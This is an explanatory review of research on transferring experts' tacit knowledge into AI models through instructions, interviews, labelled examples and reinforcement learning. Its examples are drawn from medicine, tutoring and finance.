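# Can experts' internalised knowledge be transferred into AI models through feedback or steering?

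## What do experts know that they cannot say, and when has a model internalised it?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. An experienced doctor may see that a patient is about to get worse, or an investor may distrust a set of accounts, well before either can give a convincing reason. AI developers want their models to judge this well. Few developers have practised medicine or managed a fund, so the knowledge has to come from domain experts, who have long practice in a field but need not know how AI models work. Experts can write instructions, work through examples, and mark or correct a model's answers. It is unclear whether these methods teach the model the judgement itself, so that it can apply it to cases it was never shown, or only make its answers look like an expert's.

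### Polanyi's paradox and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." He gave the example that most people can recognise someone they know among a million strangers, yet they cannot explain how they do it and would struggle to describe the face precisely. He also counted tradition, inherited practices, implied values and prejudgments as tacit, and held that science depends on them. A senior doctor's tacit knowledge therefore includes her sense of which risks are worth taking as well as her ability to recognise a rash.

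The economist David Autor named the observation "Polanyi's paradox" in a 2014 paper on employment and automation. A programmer can hand a task to a computer only after somebody has described it completely, and nobody can do that for much skilled work. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), Cho, Funk and colleagues interpret their results with mathematics tutors as reaffirming the paradox.

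AI researchers ran into the difficulty decades before it had that name. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs that reason from stored facts and rules to a conclusion such as a diagnosis. A typical rule was "if the patient has these signs, suspect this disease". Specialists did not write programs, so a "knowledge engineer" interviewed them and wrote the rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a 1984 chapter by the builders of MYCIN, a program that advised on infections, describes this work as a dialogue. The engineer and the specialist begin by naming the relevant concepts and stating how they relate. The engineer has to learn enough of the specialist's vocabulary to ask sensible questions, while the specialist gradually learns how the program works.

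The interviews did bring out knowledge that nobody had written down. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease using 55 rules. No textbook contained these rules; engineers got them by working intensively with one expert. So experts can state some of what they supposedly "cannot say" if someone questions them closely enough. But the questioning could take years, as it did when Harry Pople of the University of Pittsburgh interviewed Jack Myers, a leading diagnostician in internal medicine, for CADUCEUS, a program that eventually covered up to 1,000 diseases. When companies began to build expert systems for sale in the 1980s, they needed a faster method, and they still needed an expert who had time for interviews and was willing to answer in depth.

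Researchers came to call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In *Knowledge Acquisition*, the computer scientist Tom Gruber argues that it was the main reason expert systems failed to spread. Gruber wrote his doctoral thesis on the problem and may be inclined to emphasize it, but his comparison with relational databases is plausible. He argues that businesses settled on these databases, which are just tables of facts, because they are far easier to build and maintain than expert systems.

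Gruber's remedy was to let the machine learn directly from the expert. His program followed a person through a task, then prompted them to justify each decision. In one experiment, the program was used to interview a cardiac surgeon about a patient with signs of heart disease. The aim was to learn strategy, the sequence of tests and interventions that minimizes risk. The program needed a fair amount of diagnostic knowledge before it could present the surgeon with a case. Gruber describes learning strategic knowledge directly from experts as an unsolved problem.

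Present-day models also learn from people's solutions, mostly without the justifications. Nobody writes rules for them, and in some fields this gets round the bottleneck. AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, learned to judge positions in the board game Go from large amounts of data on earlier games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Every game of Go ends with a winner, but the result of a triage decision or an investment may not be known for years, if ever. The expert's opinion then has to stand in for the missing result.

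### Weights, activations and context

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it does this calculation. They are set during training and stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations are temporary numbers that it computes while processing an input, and they change with each input. The context is the text that the model receives with a request, which may include instructions, examples and earlier corrections. The weights are loosely like a nurse's years of practice, the context like the chart in her hand, and the activations like her thoughts at that moment.

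Training a model means changing its weights in many small steps to lower a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand radiology reports. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The student learns more from these probabilities than from the teacher's final answers alone, because they also show which other answers came close.

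### Internalising and imitating

A model can repeat an expert's rule yet fail to apply it when a case is worded differently, as in this invented example. A triage nurse, who decides how urgently each emergency patient must see a doctor, has a rule that an older patient with diabetes who complains of indigestion gets a heart tracing at once. The reason is that people with diabetes can have a heart attack without the usual chest pain. Developers train a model on the rule and a few dozen examples. Given the note "67-year-old diabetic, indigestion since breakfast", the model recommends the tracing and repeats the nurse's reason almost word for word. Another note reads "retired bus driver, on metformin, blames last night's curry, grey and sweating". The rule applies here too, because metformin is a diabetes drug and the curry is the patient's own explanation of his indigestion, but the model suggests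 giving him an antacid and having him wait.

This model imitates the nurse, reproducing the form of her answers without the knowledge behind them. A model that had internalised the rule would differ in four ways. It would apply the rule even when nothing in the request pointed to the rule or the heart. It would apply it to new cases, including ones worded differently from the examples. It would apply it only where it holds. A pensioner with diabetes and a cut thumb does not need a heart tracing, and a model that orders one is reacting to the word "diabetic". Finally, it would retain the rule in next month's conversations and after later training on other subjects.

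A model can have some of these marks without the others. A model that ordered a heart tracing for every patient would catch cases like the bus driver's, unprompted, month after month, without having learned which patients to worry about. A model given the nurse's rule at the top of every request might handle both the bus driver and the thumb correctly, but then fail if somebody deleted the rule. To distinguish such models from one that has internalised the rule, developers need held-out cases, which they keep out of training and use only for testing.

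Teachers see a similar fault in people. Writing on education in 1929, Alfred North Whitehead warned against inert knowledge, which pupils can state but not use. A student may remember foreign vocabulary in an exam but not in conversation. One explanation is that people tie what they learn to the situation in which they learned it, and recall it only in very similar ones. The student does not know when her knowledge is useful, and the nurse's rule would help a model little unless the model also knew when to apply it.

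The four marks concern what a model does, and none requires it to reason as the nurse does. They are therefore compatible with the writer Nicholas Carr's argument that people automate a task to get the outcome, and that a machine need not follow the rules a human follows. The marks matter even if all we want is right answers, because when a model only imitates experts, its good answers on familiar cases are weak evidence about its answers on the rest.

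### Where an expert's input can act

An expert's input can act in the context, in the weights or in the activations.

The easiest way to give the model the rule is to put it in the context. The nurse, or anyone else who can write, places the rule above the patient's note, and it can take effect at once without changing the weights. But the text has to be there every time as a reminder, so by the definition above the model has not internalised the rule, however well it performs.

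Changing a model's weights takes data, computing power and someone with the skill to run the training, but the change can outlast the conversation. Lasting is only one of the four marks of internalisation, though, and weights can store a habit of copying the nurse's phrases as durably as her judgement.

In inference-time steering, a researcher alters the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while answering. This is often done by adding a steering vector, a direction in the space of activations that pushes the model's behaviour one way, for example towards caution. The weights do not change, and the effect stops when the researcher stops intervening. A domain expert looking at raw activations would see only long lists of numbers, so somebody else has to find out which numbers correspond to what the expert means.

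*Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (2022), a review by Valerie Chen, Umang Bhatt and three colleagues, describes in more detail how expert feedback can change a model's weights. It starts from supervised learning, in which a practitioner (the person who builds the model) has a dataset D of inputs x with their correct outputs y. The practitioner searches a set Θ of possible parameters (the weights, in a language model) for the parameters θ that minimise the loss L(x, y; θ) over the dataset. Expert feedback can change the dataset from D to D′, the loss function from L to L′, or the set of permitted parameters from Θ to Θ′.

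The journal version, *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023), gives an example of feedback that could go into any of the three. A public official wants a model that rates funding proposals to give a project a better chance the larger the population it concerns. The practitioner can add or remove data points until the data show that pattern, add a term to the loss function that penalises the model for breaking it, or search only among parameters that satisfy it. Only the last option rules out violations. Changing the data makes the pattern more likely, and a penalty lets the model trade the pattern off against accuracy.

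Chen and colleagues also sort feedback into two levels. Domain-level feedback is a general statement, as when a radiologist says which region matters in every X-ray. Observation-level feedback concerns particular cases, as when the radiologist draws a box around the fracture in one X-ray. Combining the two levels with the three changes gives six combinations.

| | Change to the dataset | Change to the loss function | Change to the parameters |
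|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-level feedback | The expert says that rotating an image should not alter the prediction; the practitioner adds rotated copies | The expert asks for fair treatment of a group; the practitioner adds a penalty for unfairness | The expert edits the weights of a simple, transparent model directly |
| Observation-level feedback | The expert labels cases on which the model is uncertain | The expert states how costly each kind of error is, or whether two people deserve the same treatment | The expert adds an input feature that the model lacked, or removes a misleading one |

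Tacit knowledge is more likely to reach the model through the lower row, since an expert can label a case without being able to give a reason. But labelling takes time, and Chen and colleagues note that lawyers and regulators may not have it. The upper row requires less labelling, but experts have to put more of their knowledge into words. They may find it hard to state what they want in a form that fits into a loss function, and social norms and ethics are especially hard to make precise. Experts may also contradict one another, and any method of combining their feedback can favour some over others.

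The taxonomy organises earlier work, and the review does not test which combination teaches a model most. Much of that work never involved a domain expert, but the review includes it because the methods could accept an expert's feedback. The review leaves out reinforcement learning, and its taxonomy has no category for feedback that acts through the context or the activations. It covers direct editing of weights only for simple models whose weights a person can interpret, which rules out language models with their billions of weights.

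Chen and colleagues caution that further feedback may change nothing important if an expert cares only about performance on cases like those in the training data, and there are enough of those data. They see feedback as useful for goals beyond performance, such as fairness, robustness or a model that people can understand. The bus driver example suggests that feedback could also help with cases that are rare in the training data.

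In all six combinations, somebody has to translate the expert's remark into a new dataset, loss function or set of parameters, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to get to the right one. The practitioner now does this job, much as the knowledge engineer did fifty years ago, and also has to decide whether a remark is about one case or a whole class of cases. A nurse who reads a chart and says "this one worries me" may mean one patient or a whole class of patients, and she may not be able to say which.

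## How much of an expert's judgement can be put into words?

A nurse who cannot say what worries her about a patient may be able to say much more if asked in the right way. Psychologists have developed many methods for drawing out such knowledge, collectively called cognitive task analysis. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* puts the number at more than 100. In one of the simplest, thinking aloud, the expert voices her thoughts while doing the task. In others, a researcher watches the expert at work or interviews her afterwards about one difficult case.

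### Asking experts

Commoncog's *Tacit Expertise Extraction, Software Engineering Edition* lists four things to ask an expert about a difficult case: which cues she noticed first, what she expected to happen next, what her goals were, and which actions came to mind. Stephen Zerfas, then a software engineer at Lyft, asked such questions of colleagues with ten more years of experience. One of them looked at an error message that made no sense to Zerfas. He guessed from two characters in it, "-v", that the project had added a command late and that Zerfas was running mismatched versions. The project's changelog, its list of past changes, mentioned no such command. The colleague decided that the list was incomplete and told Zerfas to look for a second one, which did exist and confirmed the guess. When Zerfas asked how he could be so sure, the colleague answered that "-v" was a universal symbol.

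Surgeons, too, leave out a great deal when they describe a procedure without being questioned. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, surgeons' descriptions of how they insert a shunt into the femoral artery were about 70% more complete with cognitive task analysis than with unaided recall. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a study of surgeons teaching an emergency procedure, attributes such omissions to practice, which makes knowledge automatic. Experts then tend to skip parts of it when they describe the task.

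### Why an expert's explanation may be wrong

A complete description can still give the wrong reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people often misreport what caused their own judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

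An older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe is closer to expert problem-solving. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold both at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some of them a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and everyone who saw it credited it for their solution.

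Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly lead someone to decide that way, rather than remembering how they decided. They found that people who had only read a description of an experiment gave much the same explanations as those who had taken part. People's explanations should therefore be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If this holds for experts, a doctor will explain her judgement best where it follows the textbook and worst where it depends on a cue that nobody suspects, which is where developers most need her help.

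Most participants in these studies were students or shoppers. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They add that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not rule out accurate reports.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, attribute many of the errors to the questions people were asked. In their theory, people can report what they attended to, because it passed through short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can report the intermediate result 315, but someone who adds 3 and 4 gets 7 with no intermediate steps to report. Thinking aloud captures these contents while they are still in short-term memory. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" invites people to theorise, so it is better to ask about a particular event.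 One researcher asked pilots returning from combat to recall an occasion when they had felt severe vertigo, and then asked what they had seen, heard or felt just before it.

Even good questions cannot recover everything an expert knows. Ericsson and Simon also hold that practice makes a skill automatic, so its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory. An expert may therefore be able to report least about her most practised skills.

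More recent evidence is more favourable to self-reports. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then said how they had chosen. The researchers used a computational model to infer the actual process from the choices. People described their own process more accurately than informed observers did, which counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view that people have no special access to it. But weighing rent against floor space is very different from sensing that a patient is about to get worse.

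### Language models as interviewers

Interviews take time and skill, and several groups have recently used language models as interviewers. *Data Therapist* (2025) describes a system that questions experts about their data so that visualisation software can use what they know. *LLMREI* (2025) tested interviews about what planned software should do. The better of two versions drew out 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% in part. The researchers could calculate these figures because their scenarios set the requirements in advance, but nobody has a list of an expert's tacit knowledge to check an interview against.

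Follow-up questions matter most for tacit knowledge, and AI interviewers may be weak at asking them. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) records complaints about deep probing, repetitive questions and the absence of a human. In *Teach Your Agents What You Know (Part 1)*, the developer kevins981 (2025) describes Socratic, a prototype that reads documents, asks an expert about their gaps and contradictions, and writes the answers into text files that the expert approves. It raised the success rate of an airline customer-service agent by 10–17%. Such an agent works largely from rules on refunds and cancellations, so the gain is little evidence that Socratic can capture judgement that nobody has written down. kevins981 also concedes that it is unclear how to measure how good a question is.

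### Reading experts' replies instead of interviewing them

A model can also write the explanation itself, without an interview, by studying what experts did. Cho and colleagues tried this on mathematics tutoring, using data from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The data are 700 excerpts from real online lessons with pupils in the first to fifth grades. Each ends with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an experienced teacher would have given. In one, a pupil says that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, has 10 left. The novice calls it a good try and awards a point. The expert suggests drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike ate.

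Wang and colleagues had also interviewed two expert teachers in weekly meetings, going through the teachers' replies and asking what they had noticed, how they wanted to react, and why. They used the answers to build a framework of three decisions, which two other teachers then checked. The tutor decides what type of error the pupil made (perhaps a guess or a careless slip), which strategy to use (perhaps a hint or a simpler question), and what the strategy is meant to achieve. In the paper's notation, the reply c_r is drawn from p(c_r | c_h, e, z_what, z_why), where c_h is the conversation so far, e the error, z_what the strategy and z_why the intention.

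Wang and colleagues tested the framework by varying who made the three decisions. Teachers compared each reply with the novice's on a scale from −2 to 2, without knowing who had written it. GPT-4 averaged 0.51 with no decisions, 0.83 with an expert's decisions for that case, 0.84 with its own, and 0.26 with random ones. The framework therefore helped GPT-4 when the decisions suited the case, but the experts' own replies still scored higher, averaging 1.02.

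Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. That was as many as would fit into its context. They asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. A typical result had eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, clarifying the concept and asking probing questions. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o write steps without seeing any conversations, and write only three steps from the conversations, the same number as in the teachers' framework.

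In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 held-out mistakes. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and Cho and colleagues averaged the three scores. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each received one kind of guidance or none and wrote five replies. GPT-4o scored these for usefulness and caring only. The gap is the expert's score minus the novice's for the same mistake, so a negative gap means the novices scored higher.

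| Guidance | Model's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.843 |
| Teachers' three-step framework | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Model's steps, no conversations read | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Model's steps, from conversations | 0.716 | −0.088 |
| Model's steps, from conversations, limited to three | 0.623 | 0.463 |

The steps drawn from conversations outperformed the teachers' framework by 0.246 points when the model followed them. They also reduced the novices' gap by 0.517 points more than the framework did. Cho and colleagues infer that the model expressed knowledge that the teachers had struggled to put into words.

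### Had the teachers really failed to say it?

The separate scores suggest a simpler explanation, which is that following the steps mainly made the model's replies seem more caring. Its replies scored 0.448 points higher for caring when it followed the steps than when it used the framework, and 0.119 points higher for sounding human. The gain of 0.170 points in usefulness was not statistically significant. Among novices, the difference in caring was 0.818 points, and the difference in usefulness was again not significant.

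The teachers had mentioned caring, but only by including "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student" in two long lists in their framework. The model's steps require every tutor to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. About 60% of replies written with these steps opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% for the steps written without conversations. The version limited to three steps came from the same conversations but had no step about caring, and novices did no better with it than with the teachers' framework.

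The framework's form also put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues had condensed months of discussion into three headings with a list of options under each, and Cho and colleagues supplied the framework without advice on when to choose each option. The comparison shows that clear instructions work better than a list of options. To find out whether the teachers could have said more, researchers would have to let them write instructions as long and direct as the model's.

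It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the experts' replies. With GPT-4o, steps drawn from the conversations scored 0.284 points higher than steps written without them. Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steps drawn from conversations again beat the teachers' framework, but they were not significantly better than steps written without conversations. These models may already have learned enough about teaching in training. The older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku did worse with its own steps than with the teachers' framework.

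The scoring is also open to doubt, because GPT-4o rated the experts' own replies only about 0.04 points above those it wrote with no guidance. The human teachers in Wang and colleagues' study, by contrast, clearly preferred the experts to an unguided GPT-4. The two studies used different models and scales, and Cho and colleagues had changed the definition of usefulness to penalise replies that give the answer away. Even so, a scorer that rates experts and an unguided model almost equally is a poor way to detect expert knowledge.

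Cho and colleagues did compare GPT-4o's scores with those of eight human tutors. The rank correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, the criterion most closely related to learning. Scores from a second model, Grok 4 Fast, followed much the same pattern as GPT-4o's. Neither team tested whether pupils learned more from the better-rated replies.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o had merely copied the experts' style by varying the number of conversations it read. Steps based on one to three conversations led to weak and unstable replies, while steps based on many led to replies that consistently outscored the experts'. The researchers interpret this as learning, but a model would also need more than three examples to pick up a style, so the result fits either explanation.

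Their other check, which replaced the steps with tips from university websites, is more informative. Tips for writing tutors led to worse replies, even after the researchers swapped in mathematical terms. General tips on correcting students did about as well overall as the model's steps, and one set did better on caring, but the steps scored 0.404 and 0.603 points higher on usefulness. The steps therefore contain more than a friendly tone. However, none of the eight steps mentions mathematics, so they may be more useful because they are more concrete about what to do after a mistake. The check also leaves out the steps that GPT-4o wrote without conversations, so it cannot show that the useful part came from the experts.

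### What a good wording leaves out

A reader of written instructions still has to judge which ones fit a given case. The model's eight steps are the same whether a pupil slipped in a subtraction or guessed. Every strategy in the teachers' framework suits some pupil, but GPT-4's replies were worse when Wang and colleagues gave it randomly chosen decisions than when they gave it none. The experts also combined errors, strategies and intentions in more varied ways than the models did. This variety may reflect finer judgement, although the raters liked GPT-4's replies just as much when it made its own choices as when it used the experts' choices. Wang and colleagues warn that their framework condenses the experts' knowledge, so people or models following it may get an incomplete picture.

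An expert's words are also useful only if the reader can already recognise what they describe. "Watch for patients who look grey" helps a student nurse only if she can tell grey from pale, and it helps a model only if someone has recorded the patient's colour. Zerfas found that his questions could leave him with isolated lessons and no theory to connect them. For example, he learned what "-v" meant, but his colleague presumably knew many other such signs that had not come up that day.

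Experts can add exceptions and thresholds to their instructions, but they have to think of them beforehand. As kevins981 points out, people do not naturally list all their rules; they apply them when a situation calls for them. Investors who wrote instructions for a model reached a limit for this reason. An expert may still spot an exception at once when she sees the case, even if she could never have listed it in advance.

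## What does a model learn from experts' examples and verdicts?

Developers can record what experts decide on each case instead of asking them for instructions. Each record can be a demonstration, which is a full answer such as a referral letter, or a label, which is only a verdict such as "refer" or "relevant". Experts' tacit knowledge affects their decisions, so a model trained on enough of these decisions might pick up that knowledge.

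### Matching the expert's answers

Suppose that developers have N cases. For case i, x_i is the record that the model reads and y_i is the expert's answer. In the simplest kind of training, they search for the weights θ that maximise

log p_θ(y_1 | x_1) + log p_θ(y_2 | x_2) + … + log p_θ(y_N | x_N),

which is the total log-probability that the model assigns to the expert's answers. If the answer is a letter, its log-probability is a sum over all its words. A model can raise the total a good deal by learning that the expert always opens with "Thank you for seeing this patient", although only a few words in the letter carry her decision.

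Nothing in the formula refers to the expert's reasons. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the total is highest when p_θ(y | x) equals the proportion of patients with record x to whom the expert gives answer y. If her answer also depends on something u that the record leaves out, the model learns an average over it:

p(y | x) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u | x).

In an invented example, an expert refers every patient whose speech is slightly slurred, and nobody else. Half the patients have slurred speech, but nobody records it, and nothing in the records is related to it. A model trained on these records and her decisions can do no better than give "refer" a probability of 0.5 for every patient. If it draws its answers from these probabilities, it refers half the patients, as the expert does, but it picks them at random. It therefore agrees with her only half the time and fails to refer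 half of the patients with slurred speech. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the model already fits the records as well as any model can.

High agreement with an expert can also be misleading. If only 30% of patients showed the sign, a model that always answered "absent" would agree with the expert in 70% of cases but never refer anyone.

Most records contain more detail than this. The note on the bus driver with indigestion mentioned his diabetes drug, which was the clue, and more varied examples might have taught the model to use it. The model could learn from the slurred speech only if someone started recording it.

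### Evidence that experts use unrecorded information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experts' decisions depend on something outside the record. It studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to hospitalise. Guidelines recommend a risk score for this decision that combines nine characteristics, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin.

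The doctors hospitalised 86% of the patients, but only about 42% had an outcome that justified it, meaning they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. The doctors' decisions were right for 55% of patients, while a rule that hospitalised everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. However, the rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, and the doctors sent home only about 1%.

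The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics. In 44 pairs, the doctors had hospitalised one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44, the doctors had hospitalised the patient who had the bad outcome. Chance would very rarely produce such a split, so the doctors were probably using information that the score lacks. A model given only those nine characteristics could not learn to tell such patients apart, however many decisions it was trained on.

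One weakness of the test is that the decision can affect the outcome, since a patient in hospital is more likely to receive urgent treatment. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for such effects in general, but argue that the problem is small here because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment and the data include patients who came back.

Some of the missing information would be easy to record. For example, the score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can find out by asking. A language model that read the full medical notes would also have far more than nine characteristics to use. Other information is harder to record. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, describes how advisers learn about students' interests, struggles and personalities in regular meetings, while the algorithm has only administrative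 data.

### When a model treats its own answer as evidence

Hidden information causes a second problem when a model has to continue from its own answer. In the expert's letters, every patient who is referred has slurred speech. Suppose a model that cannot observe speech picks "refer" at random and then writes the rest of the letter. Based on those letters, the most likely continuation describes the patient's slurred speech. The model now gives slurred speech a higher probability, as if an expert had examined the patient, although he is no more likely to have it than before.

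Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this a self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* and give a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of what the expert opened and found, which omit what the expert knew. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because every box opened in its data contained one.

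The error comes from using the wrong conditional probability. Let θ be the position of the prize and a the chosen box. P(θ = a | a) = 1 holds when the expert chooses, because she knows where the prize is. The model does not know, so its own choice gives no evidence about the position, and the correct expression is P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2. Here "do" marks an action imposed from outside, without using the expert's knowledge.

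The researchers also simulated a gambler facing five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. They built a model of an expert who knew the best machine and usually chose it. When the model treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it learned only from the payouts, by the end it mostly chose the best machine in all three runs.

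Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while the expert says at each step what she would have done. Old case files cannot supply this, because they contain no expert responses to the model's own mistakes. The researchers conclude that demonstrations alone are not enough in general, and that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". They expect little harm where the input reveals most of what the expert knew. Their example for language models is an imagined chat about a fast-food menu, so their argument shows that the error can occur but not how often. The error also matters less for a single verdict than for a long letter or a series of decisions.

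### Learning the style without the facts

The missing information may also be general knowledge that the expert has and the model lacks. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied a similar gap between models by fine-tuning small open models on answers from the much stronger ChatGPT. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

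On factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, however, the larger of two models built on LLaMA, an open model from Meta, did worse after the training. Its score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitator. Nearly all the imitator's answers had an authoritative tone, whether or not they were correct.

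Training the same model on about 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in the test worked much better, raising its score to 27. The models are now old, and stronger ones have more knowledge for such training to draw on. But the ratings are still a reason to be cautious about asking non-experts to judge whether a model has learned from experts.

What happens when the examples do contain facts that are new to the model? Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2 could already answer them. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer over many attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Once it had learned them, it made more mistakes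 on questions that it could previously answer. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. Learning a new fact therefore did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. Stopping early avoided most of the damage. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% when the researchers stopped at the best moment, and 25.8% when they continued until it had learned all of them.

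Researchers have since found ways to reduce the damage. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models, whose accuracy on previously learned facts fell by about 15 percentage points. When they penalised the model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty.

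They also found that the main cause was interference between similar facts. Teaching a model about invented places with realistic names damaged what it knew about real places, but there was almost no damage when the invented places were named with random codes, even with a million new facts.

The mix of examples matters too. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues trained models on invented biographies. When all the facts of one type were new, such as which university each person attended, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The harm was smaller when the training data also included known facts of the same type, and adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of it. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reviews other remedies, such as teaching the model the relevant facts in a separate stage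 before fine-tuning.

These experiments used facts with one right answer and mostly small models, so they show little directly about judgement. But they suggest that developers should check whether a model has the knowledge the experts' answers depend on. If a pharmacist's advice depends on a drug interaction the model has never encountered, training on her advice may teach the model to confidently name incorrect interactions.

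### Training a model on investors' verdicts

A task is more promising if it is narrow and the model can read nearly everything the expert reads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by five researchers at Bridgewater, a large hedge fund. They chose six tasks from investors' daily reading:

- Decide whether a financial article is relevant to a senior investor.
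- Decide whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates.
- Decide whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question.
- Decide whether a research document is all boilerplate or also contains fresh analysis, and find the last page of that analysis.
- Find where the boilerplate begins in a document.
- Find where the boilerplate begins in an email.

Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. For example, one article reported that Donald Trump insisted Greenland was his, and another reported that US stocks had fallen after he threatened new tariffs on China. Both combine geopolitics with finance, but the investors considered only the second relevant.

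The researchers first tried giving the models instructions. When the prompt only stated the task, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy. The investors then wrote fuller instructions and redefined some of the tasks. For example, an article about a small company's stock market launch is financial but doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies, so the investors replaced two categories with three: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. Automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise accuracy further. The investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

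The researchers next trained models on documents labelled by outside contractors without investment expertise. These models did poorly, and many of the labels proved to be wrong. Having investors check every label would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a model on the contractors' labels and tested it on the same documents. Where the model's answer still differed from a label, either the case was hard or the label was wrong, so the researchers sent only those cases to the investors.

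This saves experts' time. But if the contractors consistently misunderstood what interests an investor, a model could learn the misunderstanding and agree with them, and no investor would see those cases. The method is better at finding careless slips than mistakes that all laypeople make, and an expert's tacit knowledge would help most with those shared mistakes.

The researchers used the corrected labels to train Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. They used reinforcement learning instead of the objective described above, comparing the score of each of the model's attempts with the average. The score presumably depended on whether the answer matched the label. This kind of training lets the model reach the verdict in its own way, without having to copy an expert's wording.

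A standard version of this method was not enough, so the researchers made three changes. They gave the model a batch from one task at a time, in rotation. They used a different loss function, which limits how strongly any one part of an answer can affect an update. And they penalised the model for drifting away from a teacher, which was an earlier version of itself. Every 20 steps the current version became the new teacher, provided that it had set a new record on separate validation cases. With β setting the size of the penalty, each attempt scored

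r = reward − β × average(log-probability under the student − log-probability under the teacher).

The penalty resembles the one that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts. The final test used documents held out from training.

| Model and method | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude and GPT, task merely stated | about 50% |
| Best of these models, instructions written by investors | 78.2% |
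| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, all changes | 84.7% |
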